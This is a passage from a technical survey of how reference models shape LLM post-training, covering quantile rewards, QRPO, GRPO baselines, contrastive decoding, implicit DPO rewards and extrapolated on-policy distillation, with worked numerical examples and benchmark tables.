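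### Win rates against the reference

PAR depends on how many points separate two responses, while *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) uses only which one scores higher. Its calibrated reward is the share of the reference's responses to the same prompt that score lower than the given response, with ties counting as half. The average of this reward over the policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the reference, as measured by the reward model.

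Balashankar and colleagues then transform this reward to suit how developers will use the model. If a program shows users the best of N samples, the policy needs to produce an excellent response at least occasionally. If an attacker can try N times and keep the most harmful answer, even the worst response must be acceptable. They prove that for any such procedure, there is a transformed reward that gives the optimal policy. Their transformations for these two cases improved win rates by up to 3–8% over existing methods.

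### Why quantiles make the normalising constant known

DPO needs pairs of responses to cancel the normalising constant Z(x). *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses nearly the same reward to avoid that need, so its method, QRPO, can learn from single responses with scores.

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses, so it depends only on the distribution of the reference's rewards. Estimating that average from samples is impractical for many distributions. If the rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 and β = 0.1, most of the average comes from responses that score about 10 points above the mean, which sampling almost never produces. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

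QRPO replaces each reward with its quantile reward, u(x, y), which is the share of the reference's responses that score no higher. If the reference rarely produces ties, its own quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of them are below 0.1, half are below 0.5, and so on. This is true for every prompt, reward model and reference, so the average becomes a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

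The optimal policy therefore multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(u/β)/Z. QRPO trains the policy towards this known target by minimising the squared error

[u(x, y) − β log Z − β × (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))]²

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is 0.77. The policy should therefore make a response more likely than the reference does only if the response scores higher than 77% of the reference's responses.

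### One score, two references

Suppose a response scores 2, and the reference's scores are normally distributed with variance 1. The table shows the response's reward when the reference's mean score is 0 and when it is 2.

| Reward | Reference averages 0 | Reference averages 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | 2 |
| Score minus the reference's average | 2 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid around the 85th percentile | −0.32 | −1.34 |
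| PAR, with one reference response of average score | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Quantile reward | 0.977 | 0.50 |

With β = 0.1, QRPO's target makes the response about 8 times as likely as it is under the weaker reference, because exp(9.77)/2,203 is 8.0. With the stronger reference, the target makes the same response about one-fifteenth as likely as it is under that reference, because exp(5)/2,203 is 0.067. A response that is average for the reference has to lose probability so that better ones can gain it.

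At β = 0.1, optimising the original reward would move the policy much further, raising its average score to 10 points above the reference's, a range where the reward model was probably never trained on any responses. QRPO's optimum makes no response more than about 1/β times as likely as it is under the reference, which is 10 times here. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 would impose nearly the same limit, and the limit holds however wrong the reward model's highest scores are.

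### How QRPO performs

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, including REBEL, which fits the difference between two responses' rewards. The table shows the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of each method's best model.

| Starting model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
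| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO clearly helped Llama but was no better than SimPO on Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed, the average pass rate rose from 20.9% for the starting model to 30.2% with DPO and 32.7% with QRPO.

These results needed only one reference sample per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. With one sample, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, so the reward shows only whether the response beat that sample. More samples helped when the training responses came from the reference model, because their true quantiles then cover the whole range.

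Quantile rewards become less useful once the policy is much better than its reference. If the reference averages 0, responses scoring 4 and 5 both have quantiles above 0.9999. At β = 0.1, the difference between those quantiles raises the better response's odds relative to the other by only 0.03%. With a new reference that averages 4, the quantiles would be 0.50 and 0.84, which would multiply those odds by about 30. Matrenok and colleagues therefore suggest updating the reference between rounds of training.

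### GRPO's baseline moves with the policy

GRPO avoids this loss of contrast by comparing each response with others from the current policy. It samples a group of responses to a prompt and calculates each one's advantage as

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1, GRPO gives a response that scores 2 an advantage of about +2 when the policy averages 0, zero when it averages 2, and −2 when it averages 4. As the policy improves, GRPO goes from encouraging the response to discouraging it, while the response's quantile reward stays at 0.977 as long as the reference doesn't change. Because the group baseline changes with the policy, it can't show whether the policy is better than the model it started from.

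The small group is also sensitive to extreme rewards. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that one very large reward makes the advantages of all the other responses nearly equal. For example, rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an error turns the 3 into 100, the first three advantages become −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55, so GRPO now discourages the response scoring 2 almost as much as the worst one. Replacing the mean with a more robust average doesn't solve this, so Li and colleagues also limit how far any reward can lie from the centre. PAR and quantile rewards already have such a limit.

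### Easy and hard prompts

With continuous scores and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the quantile reward has an average quantile of 0.90 and a KL divergence of 1.3 nats from the reference on every prompt, whether the reference's responses are good or bad. The log-sigmoid and PAR rewards are also measured relative to the reference on each prompt, but they flatten once the policy does well, which leaves more of the training signal for prompts where it still does poorly.

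Right-or-wrong rewards produce many ties, and how a method counts them affects the gap between correct and wrong answers. If the reference solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, a wrong answer scores at least as high as 99% of the reference's responses. QRPO's definition therefore gives a wrong answer a quantile of 0.99 and a correct one 1, a gap of just 0.01. For an easy problem that the reference solves 90% of the time, the gap is 0.9, so nearly all the training signal comes from problems the model can already solve. Counting ties as half, as InfAlign does, makes the gap 0.5 for both problems.

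GRPO also learns more often from easy problems than from hard ones. With eight samples per group, a problem with a 1% success rate yields at least one correct answer in 7.7% of groups. In the other groups, every answer is wrong, so every advantage is zero. A problem with a 90% success rate yields both right and wrong answers in 57% of groups.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, connect this imbalance to sharpening, the tendency described earlier for pass@1 to rise while pass@k falls. They derive the optimal policy when the goal is to solve a problem at least once in k attempts, with the usual KL penalty. For right-or-wrong rewards, it is the ordinary optimum with β replaced by

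β / [k × (1 − p*)ᵏ⁻¹]

where p* is the optimal policy's own success rate. The reference's success rate determines p*, so developers can estimate it from reference samples before training. The formula gives these optimal success rates at β = 0.1:

| Reference's success rate | Optimum for one attempt | Optimum for four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 51% |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 72% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 90.3% |

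With four attempts, the easiest problem has an effective β of about 28, so the policy hardly changes. The hardest has an effective β of 0.22, which allows a large improvement.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues built this adjustment into DPO, GRPO and A*PO, which trains on one new response per prompt. They tested the DPO and A*PO versions on the 2026 AIME, whose problems came out after both starting models. Training for several attempts usually improved the first attempt less than ordinary training did, but it did better when the models had many attempts. The A*PO version matched an existing method that needs k new responses per prompt. Estimating the reference's success rates added at most 5% to training time.

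## What does contrastive decoding subtract?

Contrastive decoding steers away from its reference model, the amateur, whereas a reward baseline sets a level for the policy to exceed. Steering away from the amateur helps only if it shares the faults of the expert, the model whose predictions we want, but not too many of its strengths.

### Scoring the next token

Li and colleagues designed the method for open-ended writing such as news and stories. A program that searches for the likeliest continuation tends to repeat itself, while one that samples tends to drift off topic. They score each candidate token by

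log p_expert(token) − log p_amateur(token)

where both probabilities depend on the text so far.

On its own, this score can be too high for absurd tokens. In one example from Li and colleagues, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio is so large that the token scored higher than every sensible candidate. Li and colleagues therefore add a plausibility rule, which keeps a token only if the expert gives it at least a tenth of the probability it gives its most likely token.

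Suppose the expert gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01. The table shows the scores with two different amateurs.

| Token | Expert | Amateur 1 | Score | Amateur 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.18 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.4 | −0.29 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | any | ruled out |

With amateur 1 and no plausibility rule, contrastive decoding selects C. The rule requires an expert probability of at least 0.05, which excludes C, so it selects B instead. With amateur 2, contrastive decoding selects A, although the expert is the same.

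The rule also keeps correct tokens that both models predict with high confidence. Both models gave the second half of the word "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its contrastive score was only 0.0006. But the rule left it as the only candidate, because no other token had a tenth of its probability under the expert. Without the rule, the output's score on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

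O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a weighted form with strength c:

(1 + c) × log p_expert − c × log p_amateur

This makes a token's final probability proportional to

p_expert × (p_expert / p_amateur)ᶜ

At c = 0 the amateur has no effect, and as c grows the ranking approaches that of the original score. With amateur 1, B overtakes A when c is about 0.4. Without the plausibility rule, C would overtake B when c is about 0.97.

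The formula has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the expert as the reference, the log-ratio as the reward and 1/c in place of β. The result is therefore a shift away from the expert's distribution in a direction set by the choice of amateur.

### Size, temperature and context

Li and colleagues used the smallest model in each family as the amateur, pairing GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with GPT-2 small and OPT-13B with OPT-125M. They compared contrastive decoding with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the most likely candidates. On average, human raters judged the contrastive text more coherent 2.6 times as often as the sampled text.

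Text quality improved as the size gap between expert and amateur widened. When the same model served as both, there was nothing to contrast and the text was highly repetitive. But a very weak amateur also did badly. A trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it, gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73, compared with at least 0.91 in the main tests. Li and colleagues explain that such a simple model makes too many mistakes of its own to help identify the expert's. This may not hold for every n-gram model, since *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites later work in which simple n-gram models made good amateurs.

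The amateur's temperature controls how evenly it spreads probability across tokens. A low temperature concentrates the probability on its most likely tokens, so the subtraction penalises its typical errors more heavily. A high temperature makes the distribution nearly uniform, so subtracting it barely changes the expert's ranking and the repetition returns. Temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well.

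Li and colleagues also weakened the amateur by giving it only the last token of the prompt. Such an amateur can't stay on topic, so the subtraction should favour text that does. The effect was small at best. Raters found this version more coherent in 42.4% of comparisons and the full-prompt version more coherent in 40.4%.

### Why a better-trained amateur can do worse

O'Brien and Lewis tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The expert was LLaMA-65B and c was 0.5.

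| Amateur | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 1.5B model | 56.8% |
| 7B model after 10% of its training | 57.0% |
| 7B model after 23% of its training | 56.8% |
| 7B model after full training | 49.9% |
| The expert itself, with incorrect solutions as examples | 52.0% |

The three 7B amateurs are the same model at different stages of training. Early on, it lacked skills that the expert had, so the contrast emphasised those skills. By the end, it had learned too many of them to give much contrast. The incorrect examples also gave little contrast, because the expert still solved 41.3% of the problems with them in its prompt. *LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the expert on such contrasts instead of applying them during generation, and also found that the gains shrank as the gap in expertise narrowed.

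The improvement on GSM8K comes from the subtraction, not the plausibility rule. The baseline used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and the rule never removes that token, so the rule alone wouldn't change the output. But subtracting too much lowers accuracy. With the 1.5B amateur, accuracy peaked at 57.7% with c = 0.25 and fell to 44.6% with c = 1.

Contrastive decoding also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 72.2% to 69.9%, and on bare arithmetic from 58.4% to 57.6%. When O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 GSM8K answers by hand, they found fewer missing steps and misunderstandings with contrastive decoding, but eight arithmetic errors instead of four. That sample is small, but the increase in errors is consistent with the drop in arithmetic accuracy.

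### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang and colleagues offer a different account of why the subtraction works. The weighted score can be written as

log p_expert + c × (log p_expert − log p_amateur)

The term in brackets is the change from the small model to the large one, and the formula continues that change beyond the large model. Chang and colleagues prove that if each token's logit follows a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases, contrastive decoding gives the predictions of a larger, hypothetical model. In terms of c, that model's size is

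expert size × (expert size / amateur size)ᶜ

For the 65B expert and 1.5B amateur, this gives about 430 billion parameters at c = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at c = 1. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters should be better at school mathematics, so the fall in accuracy at c = 1 suggests the line doesn't extend that far.

Developers usually take the expert and the amateur from one model family, so that size is the main difference between them. If the amateur learned from different text, the subtraction also reverses the biases of that text. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the amateur mentions Biden rather than Trump much more often than the expert does. The subtraction would then push the output towards Trump, even in a sentence about who was president during Biden's term.

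### When shared knowledge disappears

The extrapolation can also remove correct answers that both models consider likely, a problem that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question point to "bees". Both models give that answer a high probability, but only the expert also gives much probability to "invertebrates". Contrastive decoding can then prefer "invertebrates", even though many invertebrates can't fly, as the clues require.

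Suppose the expert gives "bees" a probability of 0.6 and "invertebrates" 0.2, while the amateur gives them 0.6 and 0.02. With c = 0.5, the weighted form gives "bees" a weight of 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 and "invertebrates" a weight of 0.2 × √10 ≈ 0.63, so the worse answer scores higher. The plausibility rule doesn't exclude "invertebrates", because 0.2 is well above a tenth of 0.6.

Agreement between the models isn't enough to cause this. If both gave "bees" three times the probability of "invertebrates", the weighted form would keep that ratio, though the original score would treat the two answers as equal. In the weighted form, the better answer loses its lead only if

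amateur's odds for it > (expert's odds for it)^((1 + c)/c)

When the expert's odds for one answer over another are 3 to 1, contrastive decoding reverses that ranking if the amateur's odds exceed 27 to 1 at a contrast strength of c = 0.5, or 9 to 1 at c = 1. The risk of reversal is therefore greatest with a strong contrast on easy questions, where a small model puts nearly all its probability on the obvious answer and a large one spreads its probability over several reasonable answers.

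Results on QASC, a set of science questions, fit this explanation. Chang and colleagues compared contrastive decoding with their own method, which uses models of several sizes to estimate where each token's probability would level off. They fine-tuned the amateur so that the subtraction gives these estimated probabilities. The table shows the perplexity of the correct answer (lower is better).

| Method with Pythia 6.9B | Question only | Question with relevant facts |
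|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 8.13 | 5.70 |
| Contrastive decoding | 7.74 | 5.69 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 7.77 | 5.02 |

Adding the facts made the questions easier. Contrastive decoding then gave almost no benefit, but the method that allows probabilities to level off still helped.

Li and colleagues found a related problem in summarisation. A smaller model fine-tuned to write summaries worked less well as the amateur than a uniform distribution, which is equivalent to having no amateur. They attribute this to the smaller model's most likely summaries already being good.

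### Isolating what tuning changed

Models of different sizes differ in many ways, so developers who want to target one kind of behaviour can choose two models that differ mainly in that behaviour. Li and colleagues describe DExperts, a 2021 method that contrasts a model trained on non-toxic text with one trained on toxic text. In *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025), Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela argue that a single amateur captures only some of the expert's faults, and they propose combining several amateurs with different weaknesses.

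The amateur can also be an earlier version of the expert. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a post-trained model with the same model before post-training, to separate the ability to follow instructions from general knowledge. The text generated this way then serves as training data for other models.

Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning transfer such a difference to a larger model during generation. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, do the same for reinforcement learning. They calculate each token's score as

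large untuned model + (small tuned model − small untuned model)

The untuned small model is the reference. The tuned small model has similar gaps in its knowledge, so subtracting the reference should largely cancel these gaps and leave the effect of tuning. This method needs only a shared vocabulary, while adding a difference in weights would require models of the same shape.

Without tuning, Qwen2.5-32B solved 68.6% of the MATH500 mathematics benchmark. Adding the difference from a 1.5B pair raised this to 73.7%, while a 7B pair raised it to 79.0% and a 14B pair to 80.7%. Training the 32B model directly with reinforcement learning raised it to 81.3%. The transfer worked less well on the harder AIME 2024 competition, where the 14B pair raised accuracy from 3.3% to 18.3% and direct training raised it to 27.6%. The untuned model used greedy decoding and the other figures are averages over 32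 samples, so the comparison isn't exact.

The method depends on tuning having similar effects on models of different sizes. In a small test with 50 solutions, the untuned 32B model's top prediction matched about 95% of the tokens written by its tuned version. Many of the remaining tokens marked places where the tuned model changed its approach or checked earlier work, which a small model can also learn to do. But the large model shouldn't be too far ahead of the small pair. On five of six benchmarks, the 7B pair recovered a smaller share of the gain from direct training when applied to the 32B model than when applied to the 14B model.

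### Does a specific amateur beat noise?

If the amateur's particular weaknesses matter, a weak model should work better as the amateur than a randomly damaged copy of the expert. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) tests this on looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers many times before choosing a token. The method uses an early loop's prediction as the amateur and the last loop's as the expert. For comparison, the paper also tests an amateur made by adding random noise to the final internal state.

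| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Noise amateur | Early-loop amateur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 33.2% | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Huginn, programming (HumanEval) | 24.4% | 23.8% | 30.5% |
| Ouro, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.7% | 77.0% | 81.1% |
| Ouro, programming (HumanEval) | 69.5% | 72.0% | 74.4% |

The early loop beat noise in all four rows, though noise was slightly ahead for Huginn on MBPP, another programming benchmark. The comparison favours LoopCD because Yu and colleagues reported the best of several settings for it but tested the noise amateur at only one. Tuning explains little of the Huginn results in the table, since a single LoopCD setting scored 36.4% and 30.5%. A different noise level might have done better.

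The choice of loop also mattered. Huginn runs 32 loops, and loop 8 was the best amateur of the five that Yu and colleagues compared. With loop 20 as the amateur, accuracy on school mathematics was 32.9%, slightly below greedy decoding. Its predictions were probably too similar to the expert's, as with the fully trained 7B amateur.

Most of the benefit came from the about 11% of tokens on which the model became confident early and then revised its prediction. Applying the contrast only to these tokens improved scores on school mathematics by 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 points for applying it to every token.

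### Damaging the image

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Visual contrastive decoding tries to prevent this by using the same model, given a noisy copy of the image, as the amateur. In theory, the amateur has to rely on which objects usually appear together, so the subtraction removes objects that the expert would mention only for that reason.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found a different reason for contrastive decoding's success on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the correct answers are "yes", but on one part of the benchmark the expert, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. The amateur answered "yes" even less often, so subtracting it raised the expert's share of "yes" answers to 46.4% and its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a part where the expert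 already answered "yes" too often, the same subtraction lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

A rule that chose "yes" whenever the two answers had similar probabilities scored 89.6% on the first part. It beat the contrastive method without using any information about which objects the model had hallucinated.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines the same model's internal activations. When the model wrongly answered "yes", the subtraction pushed it further towards "yes" 96.5% of the time. Even with the noisy image, the activations still contained much of the information about whether the object was present. That information appears on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels.

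Another test used captions and counted a caption as an error if it mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the image. Two conditions replaced the difference between expert and amateur with random numbers of similar size.

| Method with LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Captions with an error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% |
| Amateur with a noisy image | 57.2% |
| Random numbers in place of that difference | 51.4% |
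| Amateur with only the least informative parts of the image | 51.8% |
| Random numbers in place of that difference | 51.5% |
| Plausibility rule alone | 53.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

In tests by Bendre and colleagues, random numbers did at least as well as either amateur, and greedy decoding did best. They tested random numbers on only one model, but greedy decoding also beat both amateurs on the two other models they tried.

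The plausibility rule can help because it makes sampling more like greedy decoding. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model gives the correct answer "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. The rule removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers correctly without using the amateur. Comparing contrastive decoding only with ordinary sampling can therefore make an improvement from the rule look like an effect of the subtraction.

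### Removing the audio

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using greedy decoding as the baseline. It compared four amateurs on three models that answer questions about recordings. One amateur was an earlier layer of the same network, as in DoLa. The table shows average accuracy on SAKURA, a benchmark that includes recognising animals and emotions from sound.

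| Amateur | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Same model without the audio | 82.7% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Same model with noisy audio | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.3% |
| Same model with an instruction to ignore the audio | 76.6% | 73.7% | 73.0% |
| Earlier layer | 76.4% | 70.9% | 67.4% |

Every amateur helped Qwen2.5-Omni, but the earlier-layer amateur clearly harmed the other two models. To explain the difference, Lin and colleagues sorted each model's original errors by type and counted how many were corrected by the two best amateurs, those with missing or noisy audio. For Qwen2.5-Omni, these amateurs corrected 41% of answers that falsely claimed there was no audio and 34% of guesses and refusals. They corrected only 23% of answers with faulty reasoning and 19% of wrong answers given without reasons.

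This pattern matches the amateur's faults. The amateur's most likely tokens included signs of hesitation such as "Hmm" and "Sorry", so subtracting it made the expert less hesitant but did little to correct confident mistakes. About 80% of DeSTA2.5-Audio's errors involved faulty reasoning, and nearly all of Audio Flamingo 3's were unsupported assertions, so the method had less to correct in these models. On MMAU, a harder benchmark, subtracting an amateur without audio lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from 75.0% to 73.9%. Lin and colleagues recommend checking a sample of a model's errors before using the method, since the amateur requires a second pass through the network for every token.

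## Which reference should define a reward made from two models?

Contrastive decoding uses the log-ratio of two models' probabilities to choose tokens. The same log-ratio can serve as a reward for scoring finished responses or training a third model.

### Scoring whole responses

DPO produces a policy whose log-ratio to its reference ranks responses. A developer who keeps both models can therefore use the pair as a reward model. For two responses to the same prompt, the pair prefers y₁ if

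log π(y₁|x) − log π_ref(y₁|x) > log π(y₂|x) − log π_ref(y₂|x)

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) applies this rule to the DPO models among 17 reward models that it tests for bias against African American Language.

Leaving out the reference can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose response A has a log-probability of −120 under the DPO model and −130 under the reference, while response B has −90 and −88. The log-ratios are +10 for A and −2 for B, so A ranks higher. The DPO model's log-probability alone would put B ahead by 30, perhaps only because B is shorter.

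*RewardBench* (2024), Lambert and colleagues' benchmark for reward models, scores ten DPO models with and without their references. The models did clearly worse without the references. This is a practical problem because some developers don't document which reference they used in training.

*RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar drop when the reference, Tulu-2-13B, is removed from DPO models. With the reference, these models beat classifiers (reward models that output a score directly) trained on the same preference data. *RM-Bench* suggests that the reference explains this advantage, but the drop doesn't establish that. DPO trains the log-ratio rather than the policy's probability, so removing the reference would hurt performance whatever the source of the advantage.

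How well implicit rewards generalise is less clear. In *RewardBench*, DPO models compared well with classifiers except on the Prior Sets section, which comes from earlier preference datasets. High accuracy on one benchmark doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another, because the DPO loss is computed only on the responses in its training pairs.

### Scoring reasoning steps

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the log-ratio is too. Each token therefore has its own reward, and adding up the token rewards in one step of a solution gives a reward for that step. If three steps have log-ratios of +0.8, +0.3 and −2.0, the third is the most likely to contain a mistake. A program that checks only the final answer can't identify which step is wrong.

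*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier uses of this idea. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2024) and PRIME (2025) learn rewards for reasoning steps from labels for the outcome alone, so nobody has to label each step. PRIME uses these rewards in reinforcement learning.

The reference affects what such a reward means. If the trained model is the exact KL-regularised optimum for an outcome reward r, the log-ratio up to a given token, multiplied by β, equals

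β × log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference's continuations from that token)

minus a constant for the prompt. A step therefore earns a reward if it makes the reference more likely to finish well. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β = 1. A step that raises a weak reference's chance of success from 20% to 60% earns 0.41. If a stronger reference's chance rises from 80% to 90% after the same step, the step earns only 0.07.

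### Why ordinary distillation needs no reference

On-policy distillation minimises KL(π || π_T), where π is the student and π_T the teacher. It therefore maximises the average, over responses that the student writes, of

log π_T(y|x) − log π(y|x)

*Learning beyond Teacher* adds and subtracts the log-probability under a third model:

[log π_T(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] − [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

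Ordinary distillation trains a model π to match a teacher π_T by minimising KL(π || π_T). This is the same as maximising the average of [log π_T − log π_ref] − [log π − log π_ref] over samples from π. The first bracket is a reward made from two models, the teacher and the reference. The average of the second is KL(π || π_ref), the usual penalty, with β = 1. Ordinary distillation is therefore a form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, but the choice of reference has no effect because the two log π_ref terms cancel.

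Generalised on-policy distillation puts a weight λ on the reward. The quantity to maximise becomes the average of

log π_T(y|x) − log π(y|x) + (λ − 1) × [log π_T(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

At λ = 1 the last term vanishes. At any other value, the reference helps determine the optimum:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_T(y|x) × [π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^(λ − 1)

The target lies between the reference and the teacher when λ is between 0 and 1, and beyond the teacher when λ is above 1, a version known as ExOPD. ExOPD's target has the same formula as contrastive decoding with c = λ − 1, where the teacher is the expert and the reference is the amateur. In practice, each token's update ignores its effect on later tokens, so the two methods have the same target next-token probabilities. ExOPD trains the student to produce these probabilities, whereas contrastive decoding needs both models during generation. ExOPD also lacks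 a plausibility rule to exclude tokens that are very unlikely under both models.

### Going beyond the teacher

*Learning beyond Teacher* first tests the method with a student and teachers of the same size. The student was Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode. The teachers were two copies of it, one trained by reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics problems and the other on 25,000 programming problems. The student and teachers all started from the same model, so that model was the natural reference. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems and three programming benchmarks.

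| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student with λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student with λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning brought the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, so its shorter training doesn't fully explain why the student overtook it. But the student's advantage shrank when the teachers trained for 1,200 steps, with the student scoring 52.2% and the mathematics teacher 51.9%. Each score comes from 3,840 answers and has a standard error of up to 0.8 points, so that difference could be noise. Raising λ to 1.5 made training less stable and could lower accuracy.

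There is a theoretical reason to expect gains. If the researchers had trained the teacher using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, its log-ratio to its starting model would recover the reward, as in DPO. Setting λ to 1.25 would then have the same optimum as repeating that reinforcement learning with β reduced by a fifth. But they trained these teachers without a KL penalty, so the log-ratio reflects what the training changed, including accidental changes, and only approximates the reward.

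### The student's start or the teacher's?

When the teacher is larger than the student, the two obvious references are the student's starting model and the teacher before its reinforcement learning.

Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6, the student's starting model gives it 0.2, and the teacher before reinforcement learning gave it 0.5. With λ = 1.25, the extra push on the token's log-probability is

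student reference: 0.25 × log(0.6/0.2) = 0.27

teacher reference: 0.25 × log(0.6/0.5) = 0.05

If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the target probability is 0.70 with the student reference and 0.62 with the teacher reference. The difference comes from splitting the larger log-ratio in two:

log(0.6/0.2) = log(0.6/0.5) + log(0.5/0.2) = 0.18 + 0.92

Only the 0.18 comes from reinforcement learning. The 0.92 was there beforehand and reflects all the other differences between the two models, such as size and knowledge. Using the teacher reference removes the 0.92 from the extra push, but the student still learns from it through ordinary distillation, which continues to pull the token's probability towards 0.6.

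*Learning beyond Teacher* could use only the student reference when the teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, because the researchers had no version of it from before its reinforcement learning. This teacher scored 59.7% on the same four mathematics sets.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25, student reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8% | 13.5% | 23.1% | 25.4% |
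| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 35.1% | 42.6% | 45.3% |

Extrapolation therefore helped even with the less suitable reference. To compare the references directly, the researchers used their own 4B mathematics and programming models as teachers and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. Changing the reference from the student's starting model to the version of Qwen3-4B from before reinforcement learning improved average accuracy in both subjects, on the same four mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

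Ordinary distillation needs only the student and teacher, but any other λ also requires a pass through the reference for every response. In this test, that pass takes roughly 2.4 times as much compute with the better reference, which has 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion. Developers also need access to the earlier version of the teacher, which its makers may not have released.

Swapping the reference also changes how strongly the reward pushes the student. As the example shows, a student reference often produces larger log-ratios, so it pushes the student further at the same λ. Some of the benefit of the teacher reference could come from its weaker push, and a smaller λ with the student reference might provide that part of the benefit too.

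### A second swap with a different result

*D2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) controls the direction and distance of the target's shift from the teacher separately. At each token, it limits the KL divergence between the target and the teacher to a fixed value, so a reference with large log-ratios can't move the target arbitrarily far. It also uses only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens.

With the distance limited in this way, the teacher reference lost its advantage. Fang, Wang and Pei distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-4B-Base and measured average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. Accuracy was 45.1% with the student's starting model as the reference and 44.3% with the teacher's base model. Each figure comes from a single training run, and changing other settings moved the score by up to three points without a clear pattern, so the difference is best treated as a tie.

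The two studies also use different kinds of earlier versions of the teacher as the reference. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, the reference already followed instructions and differed from the teacher only by reinforcement learning on one subject. Fang, Wang and Pei used a base model, so their log-ratio reflects everything the teacher learned after pretraining, including how it answers. A checkpoint from just before the relevant training should isolate a skill better than one from much earlier, but neither study compares the two.

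Combining the references worked best, at 47.2%. The method takes a weighted average of the two log-ratios at each token, with more weight on the reference closer to the teacher. If the log-ratios have variances of 1 for the teacher reference and 4 for the student reference, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

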